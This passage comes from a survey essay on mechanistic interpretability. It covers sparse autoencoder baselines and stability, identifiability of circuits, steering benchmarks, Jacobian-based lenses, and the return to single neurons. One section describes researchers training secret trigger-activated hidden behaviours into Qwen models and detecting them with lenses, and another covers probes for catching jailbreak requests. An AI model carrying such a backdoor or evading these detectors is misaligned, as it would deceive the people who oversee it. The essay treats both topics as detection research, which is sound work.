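The partly random SAEs came closest to the fully trained ones in the milder version, which lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The stricter versions reconstructed activations much less well, at 0.58 and 0.60, and also did worse at editing facts, at roughly 0.6. Those two measures therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, though not from one that has learned only a little.

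Recognising a concept from one entry is a much weaker test. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match any given concept by chance, as in the salmon study. Researchers had used this benchmark to compare SAEs.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 features, and every SAE had the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these designs found only 3.

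With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Reconstruction therefore had almost no validity, in the previous section's sense, as a test of whether an SAE finds the right features. Korznikov and colleagues say that their criticism is of evaluation methods and is "not a verdict against SAEs".

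### The same dictionary, trained twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this number. They paired up the entries of the two dictionaries so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. An entry counted as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the direction that activates the entry and in the direction it adds to the reconstruction. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and directions at right angles have 0.)

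The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries for Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 33,000 entries, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's entries still appeared in none of the others. Some of these entries had convincing explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Each run seems to miss many features that a reader would find meaningful.

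Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier work on smaller dictionaries, using the original ReLU design, had found that over 90% of entries were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the ReLU design was more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity. Researchers who switched to TopK for its better reconstruction therefore lost reproducibility without noticing. Yet TopK was the best of the four designs at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. That test did not include the ReLU design, so these results don't show which of the two is closer to the truth. The ReLU design's greater stability doesn't settle the question, because a method can give the same wrong answer on every run.

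Other researchers had matched features between SAEs trained on different layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the matches.

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur in a training run with another seed, and that common, clear features recur more reliably than rare ones. They want researchers to report feature stability alongside reconstruction.

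Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the unstable features matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, how often a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because the matching rule was looser, comparing only the directions that features add to the reconstruction.

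The unstable features had little effect. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and text prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of the space of activations. Two surveyors can record the same locations in a field using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. On this account, an SAE recovers the region reliably, but the axes it finds depend on chance. This is good for reconstructing or monitoring activations, but it is a problem for claims about individual features, which are what people usually use an SAE to find.

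Gerasimov and colleagues also proposed a way to make SAE features more stable. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE had more stable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

More data helps too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B came close to the 500-million-token SAE on reconstruction but shared just 2% of its features under a strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. Reconstruction, the usual score, had almost stopped improving while the dictionary was still changing. Ghosh and colleagues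 also proved that the dictionaries will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that the training goal has a single best solution. If there are several best solutions, adding data won't determine which one an SAE learns.

### How features split and get absorbed

Dictionaries also change with size, as the examples of cats and elephants showed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) measured this for the letter "a". It used SAEs on embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers for purposes such as search. For each beginning, the table gives the share of inputs on which an entry is active.

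| Dictionary size and entry | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, entry for "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, entry for "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048, entry for "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048, entry for "ap" | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048, entry for "as" | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The larger dictionary has separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", which is feature splitting. Its general entry for "a" no longer activates on most of the inputs that those entries cover, which is feature absorption. A researcher who labelled this entry "begins with a" would be wrong about most words that begin with "ab".

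This happens because the sparsity rule in the training goal favors using fewer active entries, even though that makes the general "a" entry misleading. An SAE with separate features for "a" and "ab" needs two active entries to describe an "ab" word. If the "ab" entry also includes some of the "a" direction, one is enough. In the 2,048-entry dictionary, the "ab" entry did contain some of that direction.

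Peng and colleagues dispute many researchers' conclusion that an SAE's features only become finer as the dictionary grows. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and that these features occur in every combination. They prove that any smaller list that describes every activation exactly must then use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true list, beginning with the most common features.

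Their intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who saw a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. But to mention a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" soon work better.

The theory makes testable predictions. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas usually only about 1% of the directions from principal component analysis had matches. As the theory predicts, the general entry for "a" got worse at first as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more active entries, so splitting may come largely from limiting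 the number of active entries too strictly.

This is the best evidence so far that SAEs can find stable features. It can be reconciled with the seed experiments if large dictionaries keep the common features and add many rare ones that vary from run to run. But the evidence comes from embedding models, while most safety research is about chatbots, and nearly a third of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionaries did not persist. A stable feature may also reflect the text more than the model, as Heap and colleagues showed with random networks.

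### Many explanations of one small network

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem concerns identifiability, which means whether only one explanation fits, and its conclusion applies only to networks that meet its assumptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the identifiability of explanations based on circuits and algorithms, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the possibilities.

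Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can calculate this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the inputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. An explanation should identify which procedure the network uses and where each step happens.

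Méloux and colleagues first listed circuits, the parts of the network that could do the task with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no mistakes. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of some 45,500 explanations. They then started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. To test a match, they swapped internal values between runs, much as in activation patching, and checked that the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

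Most of these explanations contradict one another, yet each is perfect by the standard researchers use. Choosing the simplest still left more than one. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can run a complete search on a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that real models could differ. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

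*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. One is underspecification, where the data fit several explanations equally well. It mainly affects probes, saliency maps and SAEs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model and a set of sentences in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. From these sentences, researchers cannot tell whether a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish represents "doctor" or "male". The model is at fault only if the neuron represents "doctor", because it would then be inferring gender from a profession. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe's complexity, or by adding data that distinguishes between the possible explanations.

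Overdetermination is a property of the network itself. It means that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and it mainly affects methods that switch parts off. The position paper illustrates it with a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1.

| Test | Whole network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
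| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher only checks outputs, either neuron alone seems to explain the network completely. The two circuits are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other. Forcing each neuron to 1 in turn shows that both explanations are incomplete and that the right one includes A and B. It is obvious which interventions to try here, but in a large network the spare pathways may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which tests will expose them.

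### Explanations as estimates

The position paper proposes to treat an explanation as statisticians treat an estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

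where D measures the difference between two answers. If one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. In the example with two neurons, a researcher who had checked only outputs would report that A alone, B alone, or both together fit the evidence.

A report should also give the remaining error, the uncertainty across seeds and datasets, and the result of a test against a stated alternative. Besides using random weights, a researcher can compare the model with a partly trained version of itself, randomise a single block of layers, or shuffle the labels. Each comparison tests something different, and several take little more compute than running the model once.

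The proposal doesn't make an ambiguous question answerable, and researchers can still choose questions that favour their own method, provided they say so. Its main benefit is that others can see the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This leaves room for the close observation that Olah and Jermyn recommend, but it raises the question of when exploration ends, because a researcher who uses a feature to argue that a model is safe is no longer just proposing a hypothesis.

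Some people doubt that explanations need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same results. The surveyors' axes are a similar case, so the comparison suits Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features fairly well. It is less suited to competing circuits, because the circuits with only A and only B imply different results when someone changes a neuron. An engineer who wrongly trusted the circuit with only A would switch off A and find that the behaviour continued.

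A related reply is that a method can fail a null test and still be useful. Paulo and Belrose take this view of SAEs, treating their features as a practical way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This is reasonable if somebody has measured the usefulness against a baseline, since even the completely random SAE recognised concepts. Lee and colleagues add that being useful on average is not enough for some purposes. To debug a model, an engineer needs a part that has the same effect each time, but steering with SAE features often works on some inputs and fails on others.

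### Whether failures led to repairs

Probes have the best record. Researchers can now check them against randomised networks as well as with the earlier control tasks. This comparison gives smaller but more believable results, such as the late-layer representation of location. Saliency maps lost credibility, at least among the researchers who later founded mechanistic interpretability.

SAEs are an intermediate case. Heap et al. and Paulo and Belrose published their findings in January 2025, about two months before opinion turned against SAEs, and may have contributed to the change. Other researchers kept the method and have since proposed repairs, including pooled dictionaries, more data and looser limits on active entries. These repairs address stability but don't show that a feature comes from training, which would require routine comparison with an untrained network.

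Newer methods still need that comparison. Korznikov and colleagues had not tried their random baselines on transcoders or crosscoders, for example. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, produce explanations for random networks as well. These methods had seemed more rigorous because they intervene on the network.

This is one of the clearer pieces of evidence for the missing-foundations view. Researchers have known since at least 2018 that explanations can persist when a network is randomised, yet they scaled up SAEs before anyone had published this check for models of that size. If the field had been selecting for methods that pass the check, researchers would have run it before becoming enthusiastic about SAEs. Supporters of the exploration view can still point out that each failure was specific enough to suggest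 a better measure or training method, and that other groups tried several of these within about eighteen months.

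## Comparisons of old and new methods on the same task

A method can pass a null test and still be no better than the one it replaced. If the exploration view is right, newer methods should usually outperform older ones on the same task. Researchers have run several direct comparisons since 2025. SAEs did badly in most of them, while a family of methods that appeared in 2026 has improved quickly.

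### Steering and detection in AxBench

Proponents of steering had seldom compared it with prompting on a large scale. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer, drawn from a public list of SAE feature labels.

Their detection test measures how well a method tells texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to bring in the concept. A judge, itself a language model, then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

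score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points has an overall score of 1.5, and an answer that gets 0 points on any of the three has an overall score of 0. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignored the question would therefore get 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
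| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same team | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, in which another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, steered best on average. The difference between two averages, the simple method that Marks and Tegmark had used for truth, beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering, though in steering it won only about 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons. Counting words, which doesn't use the model's internals, detected concepts far better than SAE features chosen by their labels.

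The two SAE rows help explain the poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues chose each concept's feature using 144 labelled examples instead of the public label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the public label led to a different one. Steering did not improve, however. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

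In the table, probes and differences between average activations detect concepts equally well, but the differences steer more than twice as well. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found the same contrast for truth in a LLaMA model, so the result has held up across different models and many more concepts.

### The 2026 reply

A year later Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reported that SAEs could steer about as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. They took their SAEs from the same public collection, Gemma Scope, and scored them with the same formula. But they changed much of the rest of the experiment:

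| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Public labels of SAE features | Users' tags, such as "baseball", on 11 Stack Exchange forums |
| How features got their labels | A language model generated them | The tag that best matched the feature's activity |
| Features tested | One for each sampled concept | The 50 best matches |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
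| Change to the model | Added the feature's direction | Held the feature at a fixed strength |

Jørgensen and Hansen also used sparser SAEs, with about ten active entries per token, but in their checks this made little difference. Another change they name is steering strength, which they chose separately for each feature, while they say AxBench used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this difference may be smaller than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest in their reply.

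Two details weaken the claim that SAEs matched LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAE scores on new concepts, such as "baseball", with LoRA's AxBench score on the original concepts, so we don't know how LoRA would have scored on the new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them.

Jørgensen and Hansen showed that better labels matter. They replicated the original AxBench finding, getting similar results with 100 random features and their public labels. With the new labels, SAEs came close to prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. Easier concepts alone would not explain this, since they should have helped both methods. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their public labels.

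The verdict changed mainly because the two studies used different set-ups. Wu and colleagues tested whether an SAE can steer a model towards a concept from a list, and found that it usually can't. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether an SAE's best-labelled features do what their labels say, and found that many do. Both results can be true. The second is useful to a researcher who wants to know what a feature means, but less useful to an engineer who needs a particular concept that may not be among the 50 best matches.

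### Classifying with labelled examples

In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported results on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chatbot version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a detector that would still work on requests unlike its training data, such as new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). SAEs looked promising because a feature that really represented harm should carry over to new wording, whereas an ordinary probe might rely on quirks of its training examples.

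Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

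This result is more convincing because Google DeepMind, which ran the tests, had good reason to hope for a different one. It had built Gemma Scope, the SAE collection that Wu and colleagues and many others used.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) widened the comparison to 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including conditions in which ordinary probes might struggle: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. With so many datasets, SAE probes were bound to win on some by luck, so the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. Adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve the practitioner's results on new data, as it should have if they were sometimes the right choice.

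Kantamneni and colleagues also examined other proposed uses of SAEs, such as finding bad labels and misleading correlations in a dataset. SAEs could do these things, but simple methods gave similar results.

All these tasks come with labelled examples, which probes use directly and SAEs were designed to do without. The results are therefore limited evidence about the main promise of SAEs, which is to reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. They still count against the claim that SAE features are a better basis for detectors. If an SAE's dictionary contained the features that the model uses, a probe built on them should at least have matched a probe on raw activations.

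### Locating circuits and causal variables

SAE features replaced neurons as the unit of analysis, so comparing these two is more relevant to turnover than comparing SAEs with probes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with neurons. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and five models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. It tests two kinds of claim separately.

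In the circuit test, a method ranks the parts of a model, or the connections between them, by their importance to a task. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, at several circuit sizes, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. The methods that did best either estimate each connection's effect from gradients or learn which connections to keep. On this test, a 2024 refinement of the gradient approach generally beat the 2023 original.

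The causal-variable test concerns what a model stores and where. For example, one claim might be that a model answering a multiple-choice question stores the position of the correct answer in certain features of one layer. The benchmark copies those features from one question into another and checks whether the model picks the answer expected if the claim is true. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of such swaps to learn which directions hold the variable. SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation, the benchmark's equivalent of neurons.

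This result is a serious problem for the exploration view, because changing the unit of analysis brought no improvement on this test. The winning method, distributed alignment search, belongs to the family covered by Sutter and colleagues' proof about random networks, although the proof allows very flexible mappings and the method permits only linear ones.

### Three lenses in four months

Methods that translate activations into words have a better record. A language model multiplies its last layer's activation by a fixed matrix W to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens (2020) applies W to the activations of earlier layers, as if the remaining layers would leave them unchanged. It works fairly well near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the model may store the same concept along a different direction. The tuned lens (2023) adds a correction for each layer,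 trained to predict the model's final output.

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words that an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation increases slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts, and over every pair of a position t and the same or a later position t′:

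J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(earlier activation at t)

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation to be read, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own J.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and its output matrix maps the first to "Mars" and the second to "tax". A middle layer contains (0, 2), which the logit lens decodes as "tax". In one text, a small increase in the middle layer's second number raises the final layer's first number by 0.9 times that amount and its second by 0.4 times. In another text, the factors are 0.7 and −0.4. The factors average 0.8 and 0, so J turns (0, 2) into (1.6, 0), which decodes as "Mars". The Jacobian corrects for the change of direction between the layers, and averaging removes the effect on the second number, which depended on the text.

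Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model presumably represents Mars before it answers "red". A lens succeeded if it ranked the concept among its top few words at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worst because its top words tended to be the final answer instead of the steps towards it. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions, which is evidence that the model uses the J-lens's direction.

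The ranking is different when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens doing best and the J-lens worst. Gurnee and colleagues reported this themselves and argued that a lens for reading intermediate steps shouldn't be good at predicting the output.

The choice of test also affects how to read an apparent failure. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens beat the J-lens on the next-token test at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The J-lens also lost at predicting the following five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because it is supposed to capture what a model will say later. Still, these models are tiny, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the beginner computed J from at most 150 texts. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Anthropic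 invited to comment, writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

The J-lens's readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Either those layers contained nothing that words could express, or the lens was failing to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the final layer. The R-lens keeps the same formula but calculates the sensitivities differently. It treats some quantities as constants, such as the divisor in the rescaling step, and splits the influence evenly where two signals multiply each other.

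On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage tended to grow with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

But the scoring rule had also changed. Gurnee and colleagues gave credit if the concept appeared at any layer, whereas the R-lens's creators averaged success over layers, which rewards finding the concept early. Much of the R-lens's lead might vanish under the original rule, because the J-lens usually finds the same concept at a later layer. The R-lens's creators acknowledge that it is more useful for following a computation from layer to layer than for detecting whether a concept is present. Averaging suits that purpose, but the two results do not show improvement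 on one fixed scale.

Two later proposals dealt with another source of noise, the equal weight that the J-lens gives to every position in a text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) found that a small share of positions accounts for most of the total sensitivity, and that a lens built from only the top 10% to 20% of positions recovers intermediate concepts better. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026) described the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's method for calculating sensitivities and filters out irrelevant words.

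Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Their short announcement gives no figures, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The comparison also gives the J++ lens an advantage, because it is the only one of the three with weights fitted on tasks where the intermediate concept is known.

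An outside group has since tested the lenses on a task their creators did not design them for. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained hidden behaviours into copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each set off by a secret trigger. They compared the weights before and after training, extracted the directions that had changed most, and used the lenses to translate these into words. For a model trained to talk about whales, a good lens should put "whale" near the top of its list. The test covered 12 settings, made from five behaviours trained in different ways.

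The J++ lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It placed a target word in the top ten in 11 settings. The plain J-lens usually improved on the logit lens within single layers but seldom did so when the researchers combined layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues translated differences in activations instead of weights, neither new lens helped consistently.

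This is close to what the exploration view predicts. Each successor targeted a specific fault, the J++ lens incorporated the R-lens's improvement, and the newest version did best on an outside task, at least with weights. But the conditions were unusually good. Every lens here produces a ranked list of words from one matrix per layer, so researchers can swap one for another with almost no effort. Building one also takes little data, since the J-lens beat its older rivals with as few as ten texts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* also provides matched pairs in which the two lenses differ only in how they calculate sensitivities. No such substitution is possible between neurons and SAE features, or between features and pieces of weights, so the lenses are good evidence about changes of tool but little evidence about changes of unit.

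Theory arrived after the tool. Yan and colleagues proved that if activations follow a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's later activations:

J = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where f(h) is the average of the final activations that follow h. This seems to conflict with Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens beats the tuned lens. He argues that linear prediction picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, while a Jacobian captures only what a slight increase in that concept would do. The two accounts may be compatible. The theorem treats the later activations as depending on h alone, but in a real model they also depend on the other words in the text. A prediction mixes in those words' influence, whereas a Jacobian holds it fixed.

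### What the scores measure

Prompting gets the highest steering score in AxBench, though it reveals nothing about a model's internal workings. Counting words does well at detection without using the model. These methods are proper baselines for controlling a model or sorting texts, and an engineer with either goal should use whichever method works best. But if a method can get the top score on a test without giving any understanding, a high score on that test is weak evidence of understanding, and a lower score does not show that a method explains less.

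A method's score can also depend on features of the test itself. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones that did not. A detector could score higher by telling the two models' writing apart, though harder examples in the final test limit this. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge sometimes gave an answer no points for including the right topic when it clearly did.

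In early layers, the tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens does, but Gurnee and colleagues traced almost all of this advantage to a constant that the tuned lens adds regardless of the activation it is applied to. The GPT-2 replication had a similar problem. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in J made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but it won by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens, and only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts. In terms of the earlier formula, test validity was low, and selecting for the score would have favoured the wrong lens.

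Tests of intermediate concepts come closer to measuring understanding, but they assume that the researcher knows how the model reached its answer. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might first represent France and then Paris. Nanda also considers the possibility that it combines a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and never represents France as a separate step. A lens that displayed "France" would then score well for showing a step that did not happen. Nanda thinks the model is unlikely to work this way, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changes the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. Such checks make a lens's score more believable.

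The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a small network that researchers trained to follow a known circuit, so they can check a method's output against that circuit instead of guessing at the right answer. But this network has one clean mechanism for one simple task, while a language model trained on ordinary text may have several overlapping mechanisms for the same behaviour. A method that works only when there is one clean mechanism could score perfectly on the small network and fail on the language model.

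Planted behaviours in real language models are more lifelike, though the recent training that creates them may leave unusually clear traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues also had to know the target word to compute their scores, which a real auditor would not. However, they trained a control model for each behaviour on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers, a precaution missing from many comparisons. These controls revealed that two apparent detections were mistaken. In one of them, a method ranked the secret trigger just as highly in the control model, where the trigger did nothing.

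## The 2026 return to single neurons: a case study

A change in the unit of analysis is harder to judge than the replacement of one lens with another. Researchers abandoned neurons for SAE features in 2023, and some returned to neurons in 2026. This could be healthy exploration, in which the field corrected a mistake, or a sign of missing foundations, in that the field never had a sound test for choosing its unit. The answer depends on why researchers abandoned neurons and whether anyone has since answered their objections.

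### The case against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in the first research on circuits. *Zoom In* described how it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who had seen only its response to cats would label it a cat detector and wrongly expect it not to respond to cars. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

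*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seems to spread over several dog neurons, and researchers took it as an example of superposition. This made studying single neurons look hopeless. If a network combines unrelated features just because they rarely interfere, it could have combined them in many ways that work almost equally well. Knowing one of a neuron's meanings would then not help researchers predict the others, and they would have to separate the features before they could study anything.

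Polysemanticity alone did not justify that conclusion, because it can have other causes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that has no more features than neurons but stores them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. A rotation could separate these features, so the dictionary would not need to be larger than the layer.

Results from language models still seemed to settle the case against single neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The study that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons found good explanations for only 1.7% of them. SAEs also found new features in the image model InceptionV1, in early layers that researchers had already studied closely. *The Missing Curve Detectors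 of InceptionV1* (2024) describes curve detectors that nobody had noticed in single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set.

### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata found the car-and-dog circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence, though he presented his case as a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that has itself changed its unit of analysis more than once. Goodfire released an SAE-based tool with *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, retired the demo in February 2026, and published the 2026 work on parameter decomposition.

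If the network had stored its car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron in the circuit would have to combine their signals to recover it. In his first correction, Cammarata says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit where a later neuron recovers a feature this way. If he is right, researchers had only one example of this kind from a real network, and it was wrong. His correction doesn't affect their other evidence for superposition, which includes the very small networks of Elhage and colleagues.

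He also now thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Almost any two objects have some shape in common, so this kind of explanation is easy to give after the fact, but researchers can test it. If he is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and respond less to cats and cars without the V.

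Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that designers have made to image networks since 2014 to help their deep layers learn. He kept its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

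The size experiment is the strongest evidence in the essay because superposition and Cammarata's account predict different results. But it relies on one researcher's judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, and it covers only one family of image classifiers. He did publish the retrained model for others to browse.

For language models he has an audit of Qwen3-32B, which classifies "neuron poles". Neurons in most recent language models multiply two numbers:

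activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

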